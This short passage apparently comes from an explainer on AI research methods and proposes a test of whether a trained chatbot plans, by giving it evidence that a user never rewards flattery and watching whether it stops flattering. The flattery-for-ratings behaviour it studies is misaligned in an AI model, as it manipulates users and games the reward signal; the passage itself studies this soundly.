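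Even a positive result would not show whether the system plans, because trial and error could produce the same behaviour. To test for planning, researchers would change only the trained system's predictions, not its objective. They might give a chatbot convincing evidence that a certain user never gives higher ratings after flattery, and see whether it stops flattering that user before it receives any new ratings.
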